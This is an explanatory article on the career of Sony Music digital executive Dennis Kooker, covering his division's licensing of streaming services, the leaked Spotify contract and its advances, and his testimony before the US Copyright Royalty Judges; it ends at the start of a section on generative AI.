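# Dennis Kooker: career and role as head of Sony Music's global digital business

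## From BMG finance to president of Sony Music's digital business

Dennis Kooker has been president of the Global Digital Business at Sony Music Entertainment (Sony Music), the Sony group's recorded-music company, since January 2012. The division makes and manages Sony Music's deals with digital services around the world, including Spotify. His tenure roughly covers the record industry's move from selling downloads and discs to earning its money mainly from paid streaming subscriptions.

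Outsiders see little of this work because the contracts are confidential, but Kooker has explained some of it in public. He gave sworn testimony in US cases that set royalty rates for internet radio, and in November 2023 he took part in a US Senate forum on AI and copyright. In *Statement of Dennis Kooker* (2023), prepared for that forum, he wrote that his team negotiates about 600 new agreements a year.

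### How a record company earns its money

A record company finds performers, pays for their recordings and earns money when people buy or play them. Its talent scouts, called A&R (artists and repertoire) staff, go to clubs, listen to demos and look for new acts online. The company signs a handful of the hundreds or thousands of acts they consider. It then pays for producers, studios and musicians, and helps with the artist's living costs during recording. Manufacturing, delivery to digital services and marketing follow, and marketing costs more than the other two.

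That outline comes from *Testimony of Dennis Kooker*, which Kooker gave to US royalty judges in 2014. He also said that most of Sony Music's new releases do not return a profit. As a witness for the record companies, he had good reason to emphasize cost and risk. The public version of his testimony leaves out the company's spending figures, so readers cannot check how large the risk was.

Kooker spent his early career at BMG, the music company of the German media group Bertelsmann. By his count, BMG was one of six "majors", the companies that dominate the music business, in the United States in 1998. The others were EMI, MCA, PolyGram, Sony Music and Warner Music Group. By 2014 the number had fallen to today's three: Sony Music, Universal Music Group and Warner.

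Recorded music and music publishing are different businesses, although many corporate groups own both. A track on a streaming service involves two copyrights. One covers the song's melody and words, and publishers manage it for songwriters. The other covers a particular recording of the song, and a record company usually controls it. American radio stations have long paid to use songs but not recordings, so publishers earned money from airplay while record companies depended almost entirely on selling discs and tapes. Internet streaming changed that, because US law requires services to pay for the recordings they stream.

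A service that lets people play any song on demand must negotiate a direct licence with each record company. If the two cannot agree, the recordings stay off the service. Internet radio, where the listener does not choose the songs, can rely on a statutory licence instead. Under sections 112 and 114 of the US Copyright Act, a service that qualifies does not need the record company's consent and pays a rate set by three government officials, the Copyright Royalty Judges. SoundExchange, which collects the royalties, argues before the judges for record companies and performers. In 2014 the internet radio company Pandora worked under a statutory licence, while Spotify needed direct licences.

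Michael Pelcovits, an economist who testified for SoundExchange in the same 2009 case as Kooker, described the difference between statutory licences and on-demand deals as one of bargaining power. Under a statutory licence, unlike an on-demand deal, the seller cannot refuse, and either side can ask the judges for a rate if talks fail. The judges must look for the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have reached in a market, and Pelcovits used on-demand deals as part of his evidence for that rate. An executive who knows how such deals work is therefore a natural witness in a rate case, which helps explain why a man with Kooker's job testified in two.

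### From BMG to Sony BMG

Kooker gave the fullest dated account of his early career at the start of *Corrected Testimony of Dennis Kooker*, the statement he made under penalty of perjury in the 2009 case. He gave the judges a shorter version in 2014, and the two agree where they overlap.

Kooker entered the music business in 1995, according to *Kooker Rises at SME*, a January 2012 trade item in HITS Daily Double. He did not tell the judges what his first job was. His earliest work with a known date was in BMG's United Kingdom and Ireland operations, where he spent about four years starting around 1999. *Dennis Kooker*, an undated event biography, places him in London for that period and describes his jobs there as operational.

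From 2003 to 2004 he was senior vice president of BMG North America. He also listed an undated post as senior vice president for finance at BMG Entertainment, immediately before his next job. Either the two posts overlapped or he held the finance post for only months.

Kooker has a bachelor's degree in business administration from Shippensburg University and an MBA from St. Joseph's University. Nothing in his account suggests that he ever worked in A&R, the part of a record company that the public tends to imagine its executives come from.

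In August 2004, Kooker's employer became part of Sony BMG, a recorded-music joint venture owned equally by Sony Corporation of America and Bertelsmann. Sony contributed the old Sony Music Entertainment, and Bertelsmann contributed BMG Music. The venture did not include music publishing.

Kooker became senior vice president and controller of Sony BMG and held the job until 2007. A controller is, in effect, a company's head accountant, whose staff record what the company earns and owes, close the books at the end of each period and produce the figures managers and owners rely on. At a record company, they also track what it owes artists and the money it has paid them and may never get back. The post was central because Sony BMG had two parents and had just combined two sets of accounts, but Kooker has not described his work in it in his testimony.

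In a footnote to his 2009 testimony, Kooker explained a change in the company's fiscal year so that the judges would know which twelve months he meant by "2008". Sony BMG had reported its results by calendar year while Bertelsmann was a co-owner, but it went back to a year ending in March once Sony became the sole owner.

### Into the digital division

Kooker moved from finance into operations in 2007, when Sony BMG added US sales to Thomas Hesse's responsibilities. Hesse, previously BMG's chief strategic officer, had run Sony BMG's Global Digital Business since 2004. HITS Daily Double's undated report on the change, *Hesse Adds U.S. Sales to SBMG Global Duties*, lists Kooker as executive vice president for operations and finance. Kooker was to report to Hesse and help run the enlarged group from day to day. He kept his finance work and took on the physical supply chain, which got discs from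 the factory to the shops.

This reorganisation is also why Kooker's later titles included "Global Digital Business and U.S. Sales". The group combined the worldwide digital business with American sales, which still included a great many CDs at the time.

Kooker told the judges that he oversaw physical sales, the division's finances and the development of new products for artists' websites. He also said that he developed commercial policies for distributing Sony's recordings on disc and online. The CD market was shrinking at the time. He put the retail value of CDs shipped in the United States at $7.5 billion in 2007 and $5.5 billion in 2008.

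In October 2008, Sony Corporation of America bought Bertelsmann's half of the joint venture, and the combined company took the name Sony Music Entertainment. That same month Kooker, who had come up through Bertelsmann's music company, became executive vice president for operations and general manager of the digital and US sales group, in charge of the daily work of both parts. He did not say whether the buyout had anything to do with his promotion.

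Short biographies differ from the sworn account on some of these points. CDO Club's *Dennis Kooker*, a profile from a network for digital executives, dates the general manager's post to 2009–2011 and describes him as moving there from BMG's UK and Ireland division. The sworn account deserves more trust because Kooker made the 2009 statement while he held the job, faced a penalty for getting it wrong, and had nothing to gain in a royalty case from moving his start date by a few months.

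The profile leaves out BMG North America and Kooker's three years as controller, which matters more than the date. The event biography also leaves out his time as controller and the earlier finance post. Someone who read only these two would think Kooker had been an operations manager from the start, and would not know that he had spent part of his career on the company's accounts.

### President of the division

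Hesse left Sony Music late in 2011 and went back to Bertelsmann. In the second week of January 2012, the trade press reported that Kooker would replace him as president, Global Digital Business and U.S. Sales. Skates wrote in *Sony Names New Top Digital Exec* (2012) that Kooker would work from New York and report to Doug Morris, Sony Music's chairman and chief executive. According to CMU's *Sony and Universal make senior digital appointments* (2012), Morris wanted him to "further grow and diversify our physical and digital businesses". Discs were still a large part of what Kooker had to sell.

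Kooker was an internal successor who had been running the group's daily business for more than three years. He had worked in accounting, sales reporting and supply chains, whereas Hesse had been a McKinsey consultant, then head of corporate strategy at Bertelsmann, and had handled mergers and acquisitions at BMG before he took over the digital division.

As president, Kooker oversaw more departments involved in deal-making than he had in his earlier job. In 2009 he said that finance, sales reporting, research, the US supply chain and distributed labels reported directly to him. In 2014 he listed his departments as business development and strategy, partner development, digital finance, digital business and legal affairs, US sales, and RED, Sony Music's distribution service. He still oversaw finance, but most of the new departments looked for services to work with, managed the relationships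 afterwards, or handled the contracts.

Kooker promoted Ole Obermann to run digital partner development and sales from London, and appointed Mark Piibe in New York to lead global business development and digital strategy, according to HITS Daily Double's *Sony Sales Ups One Adds Another*.

As president, Kooker also represented Sony Music on the boards of several digital companies, according to the event biography. He sat on the board of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) too, the trade body that lobbies for US record companies and publishes the sales figures he quoted to the judges. *RIAA Reveals New Board Of Directors* (Nicholson, 2019) lists him as one of five members from Sony Music Entertainment on a board of 25. It does not mark him as new, so he must have joined before February 2019. He had left by October 2026, when the RIAA's *Board & Executives* list included several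 people from Sony Music but not him. The date of his departure is not public.

### Whether he still holds the post

One source contradicts the claim that Kooker still leads the division. Zonebourse's *Dennis Kooker*, an entry in a French-language financial database, lists the Sony Music presidency among his former jobs, with no end date. The entry is weak evidence that he has left the post, because it also lists him as a current director of the RIAA, which the RIAA's own list shows is out of date.

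Recent press reports, however, suggest that Kooker is still at Sony Music. On March 18, 2026, he spoke in London at the launch of the annual report of IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. Music Week's *IFPI Global Music Report* (2026) quoted him there as president, global digital business, Sony Music Entertainment. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists' music for removal*, published the same month, identifies him as president of Global Digital Business and US Sales. It also reports him speaking for the company about AI imitations of its artists, which a former executive would be unlikely to do.

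No departure or successor appears to have been announced since then. Kooker very probably still holds the post in December 2026, although the last firm confirmation is more than eight months old.

His exact title is a little uncertain because two versions have been in use for years, one that includes US sales and one that doesn't. The heading of his 2023 Senate statement includes US sales, but in the text he calls himself president of the Global Digital Business and describes only digital deals, licensing and new technology. Sony Music may have moved US sales elsewhere, or people may just be shortening a long title. "President of the Global Digital Business" is the safe title to use because it is part of both versions.

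## How his division licenses and manages music services

On April 28, 2015, Kooker testified before the Copyright Royalty Judges in Washington that he led more than 350 people and was responsible for close to $1.5 billion in worldwide revenue. His testimony is in the hearing transcript, part of the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Digital Performance* (2015).

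A partner development team managed Sony Music's top 20 digital partners worldwide. A business development team dealt with companies new to Sony Music and with existing partners that wanted to try a new kind of service. US sales covered both discs and digital music. Kooker, who is not a lawyer, also had a legal and business affairs team that worked mainly on digital deals. That team also spent a lot of time fighting piracy around the world and worked with the company's government relations staff in important markets.

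Kooker had no control over finding artists, recording them or the labels' own marketing, but his sales staff competed for good positions inside the services, such as promotional slots. He told the judges that this "shelf space" was as limited online as in a shop, because a service may carry every song but can put only a few in front of the listener.

Pandora had more than 70 million users, but it was a statutory licensee, so Sony had no contract with it to manage and nobody on the partner team worked on its account. Pandora's lawyer, Todd Larson, suggested that the service might supply about 10% of Sony's revenue, and Kooker said he did not know the figure offhand. Kooker's staff did use the statutory services and follow their published results, because many of the people Sony wanted as paying subscribers listened to them.

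### From first meeting to signature

Kooker said his team met new businesses every week. The team could negotiate small deals on its own while he monitored their progress, and most of these deals then came to him for approval. He was more likely to join the negotiations for large deals. The largest needed approval from Morris, the chief executive, and sometimes from the board, and Kooker prepared the recommendation.

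Kooker had the final say on many deals but not on the biggest. He said he had most likely been involved in approving the majority of Sony's major deals of the previous five years.

Michael Sturm, a lawyer for the broadcasters, asked whether services ever told Sony that another record company had offered them a better price. "It always happens," Kooker replied. He said he had never lowered a rate in response, or to get Sony's recordings played more often.

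Shops often match a cheaper rival's price, but Kooker refused every time. He could probably do this because a streaming service can't replace Sony's catalogue with Universal's, as its customers expect to find both. For the same reason, a service had little to gain from using one record company's lower price to bargain with another.

After Sony and a service sign a license, Sony delivers its recordings with data that identifies each one. The service uses this data to display the music correctly and to report what people played. Sony uses those reports for its accounts and its statements to artists and producers. Mistakes in the data can therefore affect what an artist earns, so Kooker's experience as a controller is relevant to running the division.

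### The usual terms

In his 2014 written testimony, Kooker listed the terms Sony Music normally wanted from a service and gave a commercial reason for most of them. The statutory licence contains none of these terms.

The contracts usually ran one to three years. Kooker did not want Sony stuck with a bad price while the market was changing, and short contracts let the company reassess whether a service was viable and what it should pay. For a longer deal, Sony generally wanted a large payment in case the service became very successful, and some right to end the deal if it did badly. Kooker contrasted Sony's short contracts with the five-year term of the statutory licence, which he called "an eternity in the digital marketplace".

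Services also had to send detailed usage reports and accept technical and financial audits. Streaming companies count their own streams and income, so Sony needed audits to check both figures. Sony also received other data on listeners, which it used to decide what to offer them.

The contracts set rules for security and audio quality. Kooker did not explain the security rules, but a service holds copies of a huge number of recordings, and a leak would add to the work of his anti-piracy staff.

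Sony could also hold some tracks back, either because its contract with the artist required it or for commercial reasons. For example, it might give one service a new recording before the others in return for promotion or a sponsorship. Kooker complained that the statutory licence made holding tracks back less effective, because internet radio services could start streaming a recording as soon as Sony released it to the public.

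The public version of the testimony leaves out the payment formulas but includes their purpose. Sony wanted fair pay whatever the service's business model, and a share of the money if the service did well. For free listening, Sony sought terms that would raise average revenue per user (ARPU), an aim central to Kooker's argument to the judges, though some text is missing from that passage too.

### The leaked Spotify contract

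Some details of the kind that had been missing became public on May 19, 2015, three weeks after Kooker testified, when the technology site The Verge published Sony Music's 2011 contract with Spotify for the United States and Canada. Sony's lawyers demanded four times that the contract be removed, according to Business Insider's *Here the key details from the secretive Spotify contract*. The Verge took the contract down but left its article up.

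The terms had already spread by then. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony*, an article on the company's response to the leak, set out the main ones:

| Term | What Spotify agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| Advances | $9 million in the first year, $16 million in the second and $17.5 million in an optional third: up to $42.5 million |
| Revenue share | 60% of Spotify's monthly gross revenue, multiplied by Sony's share of all streams |
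| Free service | A royalty of $0.00225 a stream, or $2.25 for a thousand |
| Advertising | Up to $9 million of advertising space on Spotify over three years |

A "most favoured nation" clause covered the advances. As GW Law (2015) explained, such a clause promises one party that nobody else will get a better deal. Kooker had told the judges that he never lowered his price to match a rival's, but this clause required Spotify to raise Sony's advance if it paid a rival more for each percentage point of market share.

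Most of the argument that followed was about the advances. An advance is a prepayment of royalties, and the service recoups it as people listen. If they listen less than expected, the record company keeps money that no recording has earned, which the industry calls "breakage".

Suppose a service grosses $10 million in a month and pays 60% of that, or $6 million, to rights holders. Sony has 25% of the streams, so it earns $1.5 million. If the service's advance to Sony for the month was $2 million, the remaining $0.5 million isn't tied to any particular recording. Sony's contracts with its artists are mostly about what their recordings earn, so it isn't obvious who should get this money.

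Breakage can shrink as a service grows. Suppose the same service grosses $15 million the next month and pays another $2 million advance. Sony's share of that month's revenue is $2.25 million. If the contract counts the two months together, Sony has earned $3.75 million against $4 million in advances, and the breakage falls to $0.25 million. It may disappear if the service keeps growing, but it can be large if the service fails.

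### The argument over who got the money

Engadget's *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015) said on the day of the leak that musicians had probably received little or none of the advance money. The Trichordist's *Verge leak shows how Sony let Spotify get off cheap* (2015) disagreed the same day, even though the site usually sides with artists. It called $42.5 million low for a company of Sony's size and guessed that Spotify had recouped it. If so, Sony would owe artists their normal royalties on the streams, and the advance would only have changed when Sony got paid.

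Artists' managers made a broader complaint to European and American officials in the International Music Managers Forum's *Open letter on Record Label and Music Publisher Deals* (May 21, 2015). The managers wrote that artists could not check whether they got a fair share of deals they were not allowed to see. They also objected to the advertising, arguing that record companies take a large share of royalties partly because they pay for marketing, so if Spotify gives a company free advertising, perhaps the artist's share should go up.

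Sony replied publicly that it "voluntarily credits breakage from all digital services to artist accounts". It said the policy covered advances, guarantees and flat payments, whether or not it could connect them to particular recordings.

On May 22, Kooker sent the staff a longer defence to use with artists and their managers. It also leaked, and Music Business Worldwide's *Leaked Sony email* printed it in full. He wrote that Spotify had recouped virtually all of its advances through normal use. The breakage on the whole contract was $263,000, which Sony processed in 2014 and paid to artists under its policy. On newer deals, he said, artists had not yet received breakage because Sony calculated it only after a contract ended and the final reports came in.

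Kooker also said that Sony asked for advances when nobody yet knew what a business model was worth, and when it wanted to be sure that a new company was serious. A start-up that has already paid for the music has a strong reason to find customers for it. But advances also make it harder for a company with little money to start, a drawback Kooker did not mention.

Kooker wrote that Sony used the advertising space to promote its artists and never sold it. He said the space had not changed what Sony spent on marketing. If true, this rebuts the managers' suggestion that Spotify was covering a cost that Sony should have paid.

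The $263,000 figure is about 0.6% of the maximum advances, or about 1% if Spotify paid only for the first two years. If it is right, Engadget's suspicion was largely wrong for this contract, and The Trichordist guessed well. But the figure comes from Kooker himself, in an email written to defend the company, and he published no accounts to support it.

Spotify was also an easy case for Sony because it grew quickly enough for its royalties to catch up with the advances. Services that struggled would have left more breakage (advances not matched by royalties), but Kooker gave no figures for them.

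He also didn't say how Sony divides breakage among artists. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that Sony said it "shares" the money but not how much artists receive. Many artists still owe their record company money from their advances, so any amount that Sony "credits" to their accounts may reduce that debt without paying them any cash. Sony later went further with the proceeds of its Spotify shares, deciding to pay artists their part without deducting what they owed. In *MMF on Spotify equity*, Annabella Coldrick welcomed that decision and asked record companies to do the same with other income that they can't tie to particular recordings.

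The policy was also voluntary, so Sony could presumably change it. In a lawsuit brought by 19 Entertainment, the company behind *American Idol*, Sony took a much narrower view of what it had to share. Complete Music Update reported that Sony cited earlier American cases about settlements with piracy services. Sony argued that it could keep all money recovered on a general basis because no royalty clause required it to share that money. The publication pointed out that a record company could in theory have made the same argument about breakage.

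19 Entertainment also alleged that Sony had accepted advertising on Spotify instead of charging market rates for the *Idol* recordings. Kooker's email does not refute this, because Sony could have used all the advertising to promote its artists and still have given up royalties to get it. Fortune (2015) stressed that the allegations were unproven and doubted that Sony would cheat its artists to help Spotify, of which it owned only about 5%.

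More lawsuits seemed possible for a time. In *As ‘breakage’ debate continues, could things go legal?*, Cooke (2015) relayed lawyers' reports that artists might sue over the advances, but added that people in the business already knew how such deals worked and had learned little from the leak except the numbers. Sony and Spotify renewed their partnership in 2025, according to RouteNote's *Spotify and Sony Music Group extend partnership* (2025). The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports a complaint about AI licences similar to the managers' earlier one.

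### Counting the deals

Kooker told the royalty judges in 2015 that Sony Music had about 450 licensed partners worldwide. In his 2023 Senate statement, he reported close to 300 active catalogue licences, about 600 new agreements a year and about 100 negotiations under way at any time.

The 450 figure is a number of companies and the 300 figure is a number of contracts of one type, so the drop does not show that the business shrank. A company that wants only a few recordings may be a licensed partner without having a catalogue licence, and a large company may have several licences.

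If catalogue licences still ran for one to three years in 2023, renewing all 300 would have produced between 100 and 300 agreements a year. At least half of the 600 agreements signed a year must therefore have been something else, perhaps amendments, trials or licences for a limited set of recordings. If 100 negotiations were open at a time and 600 a year ended in a signature, the average one lasted two months at most. A contract like Spotify's probably took longer, so many of the others must have been quick and fairly routine. Kooker could not have negotiated more than a small share of the agreements himself.

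### Distributors and reporting lines

RED, the distribution service in Kooker's group, served independent labels, which added to Sony's market share. Kooker told the judges in 2014 that Sony accounted for 28.2% of CD albums and 26.5% of digital albums in the United States. Those figures included both Sony's own music and music it distributed for others.

The Orchard, another Sony Music distributor, is a separate division. In 2022 Sony combined The Orchard's product and engineering teams with those of Kooker's group and put Jacob Fowler in charge of the combined teams. Fowler reports to Kevin Kelleher, the chief operating officer, not to Kooker, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jacob Fowler elevated to EVP and Chief Product Officer at Sony Music*.

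Kooker kept responsibility for data analysis. At about the same time, Rachel Chernoff, who had run partner development for three years, took over a combined data science and analytics team and reported to him, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Rachel Chernoff appointed SVP of Data Science and Analytics at Sony Music*.

An older profile of Kooker lists direct sales to fans among his responsibilities, but Christopher Södergren was appointed to lead that business in September 2025 and reports to Kelleher, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Christopher Södergren to lead Direct-to-Consumer strategy at Sony Music in newly-created role*. Stephanie Yu, who became general counsel in 2026, reports to both Kelleher and Rob Stringer, the chairman of Sony Music Group, according to Interspace Music's *Sony Music Appoints Stephanie Yu as EVP and General Counsel*. Yu succeeded Julie Swidler,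 whom Kooker had named in his 2015 email as the other person to ask about breakage.

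## His case for paid streaming before the US royalty judges

Most of Kooker's work concerned prices that Sony could refuse, but the Copyright Royalty Judges set the statutory rate for internet radio. Kooker testified about that rate for SoundExchange in two cases, and Sony's business changed a great deal between them.

The first case began in January 2009 and covered rates for 2011 to 2015. Kooker gave written testimony in 2009 and appeared in person in 2010. Many webcasters had recently settled with SoundExchange, so only three licensees took part, one of them only to defend its settlement. An appeals court later held that the judges' appointments violated the Constitution, and newly appointed judges decided the case again in 2014. Kooker appeared before the new judges in 2015.

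The second case, on rates for 2016 to 2020, was much larger. Pandora, the radio group iHeartMedia, Sirius XM and the National Association of Broadcasters all opposed SoundExchange. The judges heard 47 witnesses and admitted more than 12,000 pages of exhibits, according to their final ruling, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting Digital* (2016). Kooker filed written testimony in 2014, testified in person on April 28, 2015, and testified again on May 29 to respond to the services' evidence.

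In the April transcript from the Copyright Royalty Board, Kooker recalled that downloads had brought in "probably well over 90 percent" of Sony's digital revenue in 2010. By March 2015, Sony's US digital revenue was about 60% downloads and 40% streaming. Judge David Strickler asked how much of the streaming money came from on-demand services, and Kooker guessed 60%. If he was right, the internet radio services he complained about supplied about 16% of Sony's US digital revenue and about 12% of its overall US revenue.

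### The argument

Kooker made a brief version of the case in 2009. He told the judges that the market was "slowly migrating" from owning digital music to accessing it, and that people have only so many hours a day to listen. On-demand services such as Napster and Rhapsody paid Sony more per user and per play than internet radio did, so Sony would lose money when listeners spent an hour on internet radio instead of on one of those services.

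By 2014 Kooker's argument was longer, and it started with the fall in sales. The retail value of music sold in the United States fell from $14.5 billion in 1999 to just under $7 billion in 2013, although he said people were listening to more music than ever. Industry revenue from downloads had started to fall too, dropping 12% in the first half of 2014, while streaming revenue rose 28%.

A record company can count download sales, but a streaming subscriber pays the same each month however many songs she plays. The company's income from streaming therefore depends on how many people use a service and how much each of them brings in, which is why Kooker's division had switched to measuring average revenue per user (ARPU).

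He estimated in his testimony that record companies received, at wholesale, $50 a year from each download buyer, $70 from each paying subscriber and $4 from each user of a free service. These are almost certainly totals for all record companies, not Sony's share alone. The $70 is 58% of the $119.88 a year that many subscriptions cost, close to the 60% of revenue that Spotify's leaked contract set aside for recordings.

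Suppose 100 people who buy downloads bring in $5,000 a year. If all of them subscribe instead, the total rises to $7,000. If only 50 subscribe and the others use free services, it falls to $3,700. To keep revenue level, about 70 must subscribe, bringing in $4,900, while the 30 free listeners add $120. One subscriber brings in more than 17 times as much as a free listener, so revenue depends almost entirely on how many people subscribe.

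But this calculation applies only to people who already bought music. Kooker agreed under cross-examination that Sony earned nothing per user from broadcast radio, so someone who used to listen to FM radio and bought no music is worth an extra $4 a year to Sony after switching to Pandora. Much of the case depended on how many of Pandora's users would otherwise have paid for music.

Kooker did not think advertising could close the gap between $4 and $70. Pandora's free service ran at most three minutes of advertisements an hour, compared with 17.5 minutes on broadcast radio. He calculated that the service earned $6.42 per user from advertising in 2013.

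He blamed the slow growth of subscriptions partly on what he called convergence between radio-like and on-demand services. In his account, the statutory licence had set low rates for something like radio, where the listener picks a genre and the service picks the songs. Services under that licence now let listeners vote songs up or down and used the votes to choose what came next. They also offered playlists and recommendations and worked on phones. On-demand services, meanwhile, were adding playlists for people who did not want to choose every song.

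Phones mattered most in practice. In Europe, Sony and its partners had used mobile listening as the main selling point for upgrading from a free service to a paid one. They couldn't do this in the United States because internet radio was already free on phones. A listener who had spent months training a Pandora station would also lose that work by moving to Spotify.

Sony licensed free tiers, and Kooker did not oppose free listening in itself, but the company wanted those tiers to lead people to subscribe. Statutory services had no duty to encourage subscriptions, and they paid less for recordings than on-demand services did. Kooker argued that competition from statutory services lowered the rates Sony could negotiate with other services, though he gave no public example of a contract affected in this way.

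Finally, Kooker disputed an argument webcasters often use to defend low rates, that people who hear a song on internet radio go on to buy it. "Streaming is not promoting sales of product," he wrote. "It is the product." He argued that promotion means giving away a little music to sell more of it, whereas Pandora's users listened for an average of 22.5 hours a month, with no end date.

As evidence, he compared Billboard's download charts for 2013 and 2014. At every position in the top 200 but one, the 2014 song had sold fewer copies than its 2013 counterpart. The exception was Pharrell Williams's "Happy", a Sony release. The comparison is good evidence that download sales were falling but poor evidence of the cause, because the growth in paid subscriptions that Kooker wanted would also have reduced downloads. Under questioning by Larson, Pandora's lawyer, Kooker agreed that he had presented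 no evidence that statutory webcasting caused the decline.

### Sweden, Germany and the United States

Kooker's best attempt to isolate the effect of internet radio was a comparison of three countries:

| Country | Digital share of revenue | Subscription uptake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 3% |
| Sweden | 82% | 20% |
| Germany | 24% | 3% |

The United States was nearly as digital as Sweden, but Americans subscribed at the same rate as Germans. Free services such as YouTube were common in all three countries, so they could not explain the difference. Kooker said one big difference was that the United States had large free services operating under its statutory licence, while the other two countries did not.

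Germany doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had no large statutory services and its uptake was just as low. Kooker called Germany a "late adopter" market, which is reasonable given that physical products still brought in three quarters of the revenue there. But this means that low uptake can have other causes, and the United States had some possible ones. Spotify opened in Sweden, its home country, almost three years before it reached the United States. Americans also had a strong habit of buying downloads, which were still the larger part of that 72%.

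The comparison is consistent with Kooker's argument, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of Pandora from the effect of iTunes or of Spotify's head start.

### Under questioning

Kooker said that most people are both "lean forward" listeners, who choose their songs, and "lean back" listeners, who let someone else choose. Strickler asked whether this came from research or was anecdotal. "Probably more anecdotal," Kooker said, before mentioning data from the services and studies he could not name. When SoundExchange's lawyer gave him another chance to answer, he said he had used the word only because he couldn't cite the specific research.

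Kooker confirmed to Sturm, the broadcasters' lawyer, that he did not run talent scouting, recording or the labels' marketing, although his written testimony began with the cost of all three. He also agreed that Sony still promoted its music on radio, and he had no basis to dispute a colleague's statement that Sony's major labels employed well over a hundred people to do so.

Sturm then produced an article quoting Kooker as saying at a 2012 music conference that there was "no evidence that any one model is seriously damaging any other model". Kooker answered that the question had been about subscription streaming, not internet radio. That may be so, but "any one model" is a broad phrase, and he had used it only two years before he filed testimony about such damage.

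Larson's questions weakened the central claim more. Kooker conceded that his testimony contained no empirical evidence that people used internet radio as a substitute for on-demand services. It also did not show how many people would pay the usual $10 a month. He had not researched whether more advertisements on Pandora would lead its users to subscribe, and he agreed that none of Pandora's newer features let a listener choose and play a particular song.

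About 70% of the transcript pages covering Kooker's April testimony are sealed, including all of iHeartMedia's cross-examination. The judges closed the hearing to protect contract terms and company data, so Kooker may have had better evidence than the public pages show, and he may also have made more concessions.

The final ruling is the main source on his May appearance. For his rebuttal, Kooker had tested how closely internet radio could imitate an on-demand service. When he started an iHeart station by naming the singer Meghan Trainor, her then best-selling song played first in 92% of trials. In 68%, at least three of the first seven songs were hers.

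The services objected to the way he ran his tests. Kooker admitted that he had used a new account, so Pandora had little information about his tastes beyond the artist he named. He had registered as a 25-year-old woman because, in Sony's experience, such listeners wanted pop hits, and he had skipped songs, which could affect what played next. The tests showed that someone who wanted a current hit might hear it quickly, but they did not show how often this happened to ordinary listeners.

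### What the judges decided

SoundExchange wanted services to pay a fixed amount per play or 55% of their revenue, whichever was greater. The judges refused the revenue share and set separate rates for free and subscription internet radio:

| | SoundExchange's request | Judges' decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free services, 2016 | $0.0025 a play | $0.0017 a play |
| Subscription services, 2016 | $0.0025 a play | $0.0022 a play |
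| 2017 to 2020 | Rising to $0.0029 | Changes with consumer prices |

SoundExchange had asked for $2,500 per million plays on free services, and the judges set the rate at $1,700. Their 2015 rate was $2,300, so webcasters that had been paying it would now pay about a quarter less. Pandora had been paying under a separate settlement. The new rate was still far above the $500 per million plays that broadcasters had proposed for putting their radio programmes online.

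Kooker's convergence argument had a precise job in SoundExchange's case. Its economist, Daniel Rubinfeld, wanted to work out a fair internet radio rate from contracts with on-demand services, and this made more sense if the two kinds of service were becoming alike. He assumed that royalties should take the same share of the subscription price in both markets:

internet radio royalty = on-demand royalty × (internet radio price ÷ on-demand price)

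On-demand subscriptions cost an average of $9.86 a month and internet radio subscriptions about $5, so Rubinfeld halved the on-demand royalty. After smaller adjustments, such as one for skipped songs, he arrived at $0.002376 a play for 2014. He then added yearly increases to reach the $0.0025 that SoundExchange requested.

The judges agreed that the services had become more alike and competed for listeners. But they wrote that the evidence about people's willingness to pay "swamped" these points. A survey by Daniel McFadden, another of SoundExchange's economists, had found two distinct groups: people who would pay for streaming and people who were averse to paying at all. The judges therefore used Rubinfeld's method only for subscription internet radio. For free services, they looked to contracts that Pandora and iHeartMedia had negotiated with record companies.

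The judges also supported this split by quoting Kooker's testimony that it was hard to get consumers to "open their wallet" for something similar to what they could have for free. He meant this as a complaint about competition from free alternatives, but the judges took it as evidence that many listeners would not pay.

The services also cited his testimony that Sony never cut its price to match a rival's, as evidence that record companies did not compete on price for on-demand services. Internet radio is different because the service chooses the songs and can play more music from whichever company charges less, which the judges called "steering". Pandora and iHeartMedia had already won lower rates in return for extra plays. The judges decided that on-demand prices were too high to use unchanged and reduced Rubinfeld's figure to allow for steering.

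The judges found testimony from industry witnesses on both sides, including Kooker, "unhelpful and essentially self-serving" on whether free listening promotes or replaces other uses of music. They preferred surveys and statistical studies, although most of those had problems too.

SoundExchange surveyed Pandora users about what they would listen to if they lost the service, and 43.3% chose Spotify or another rival streaming service. The judges rejected the survey partly because it did not mention prices. They trusted a telephone poll of 2,006 people by Larry Rosin, a witness for the services. At most 1.6% of internet radio users in his poll said internet radio was replacing time on an on-demand service, and 91% of respondents were unlikely to pay $9.99 a month for an on-demand service.

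The services' argument that they promoted music sales did not win them a lower rate either. Todd Kendall, an economist for iHeartMedia, studied 10,000 computers and concluded that internet radio promoted music sales 15 times as effectively as on-demand services. His data counted Spotify as in use whenever the program was open, even if nobody was listening, so the judges could not rely on the comparison. Pandora's own experiments found that playing music on the service raised its sales. The judges did not use that result to lower the rate, because they assumed companies had already allowed for promotion when they negotiated the contracts used as benchmarks.

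Kooker's testimony helped SoundExchange on the narrower question of whether radio programmes promote music as well online as they do over the air. The broadcasters argued that they do. The judges disagreed, citing Kooker among others, because online listeners have more stations to choose from and can hear them from anywhere. The broadcasters did not get the separate, lower rate they wanted.

SoundExchange appealed, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling in September 2018. By then, Americans were subscribing in large numbers even though free internet radio was still available. According to the RIAA, the average number of paid subscriptions in the United States rose from about 11 million in 2015 to 100 million in 2024. Kooker was right that the business would come to depend on subscribers, but he had overestimated how much free internet radio would hold them back. Rosin,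 whose poll the judges had trusted, was further off, having concluded that there was only a small market for paid streaming.

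## How he came to speak for Sony Music on generative AI

The webcasting cases were about how much internet radio should pay for recordings. Some developers of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or music after training on existing examples, argue that they need not pay at all. If training counts as fair use, they can copy Sony's recordings for it without permission or payment, which would be worse for Sony than the statutory rates Kooker had complained about.

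### Where AI met his job

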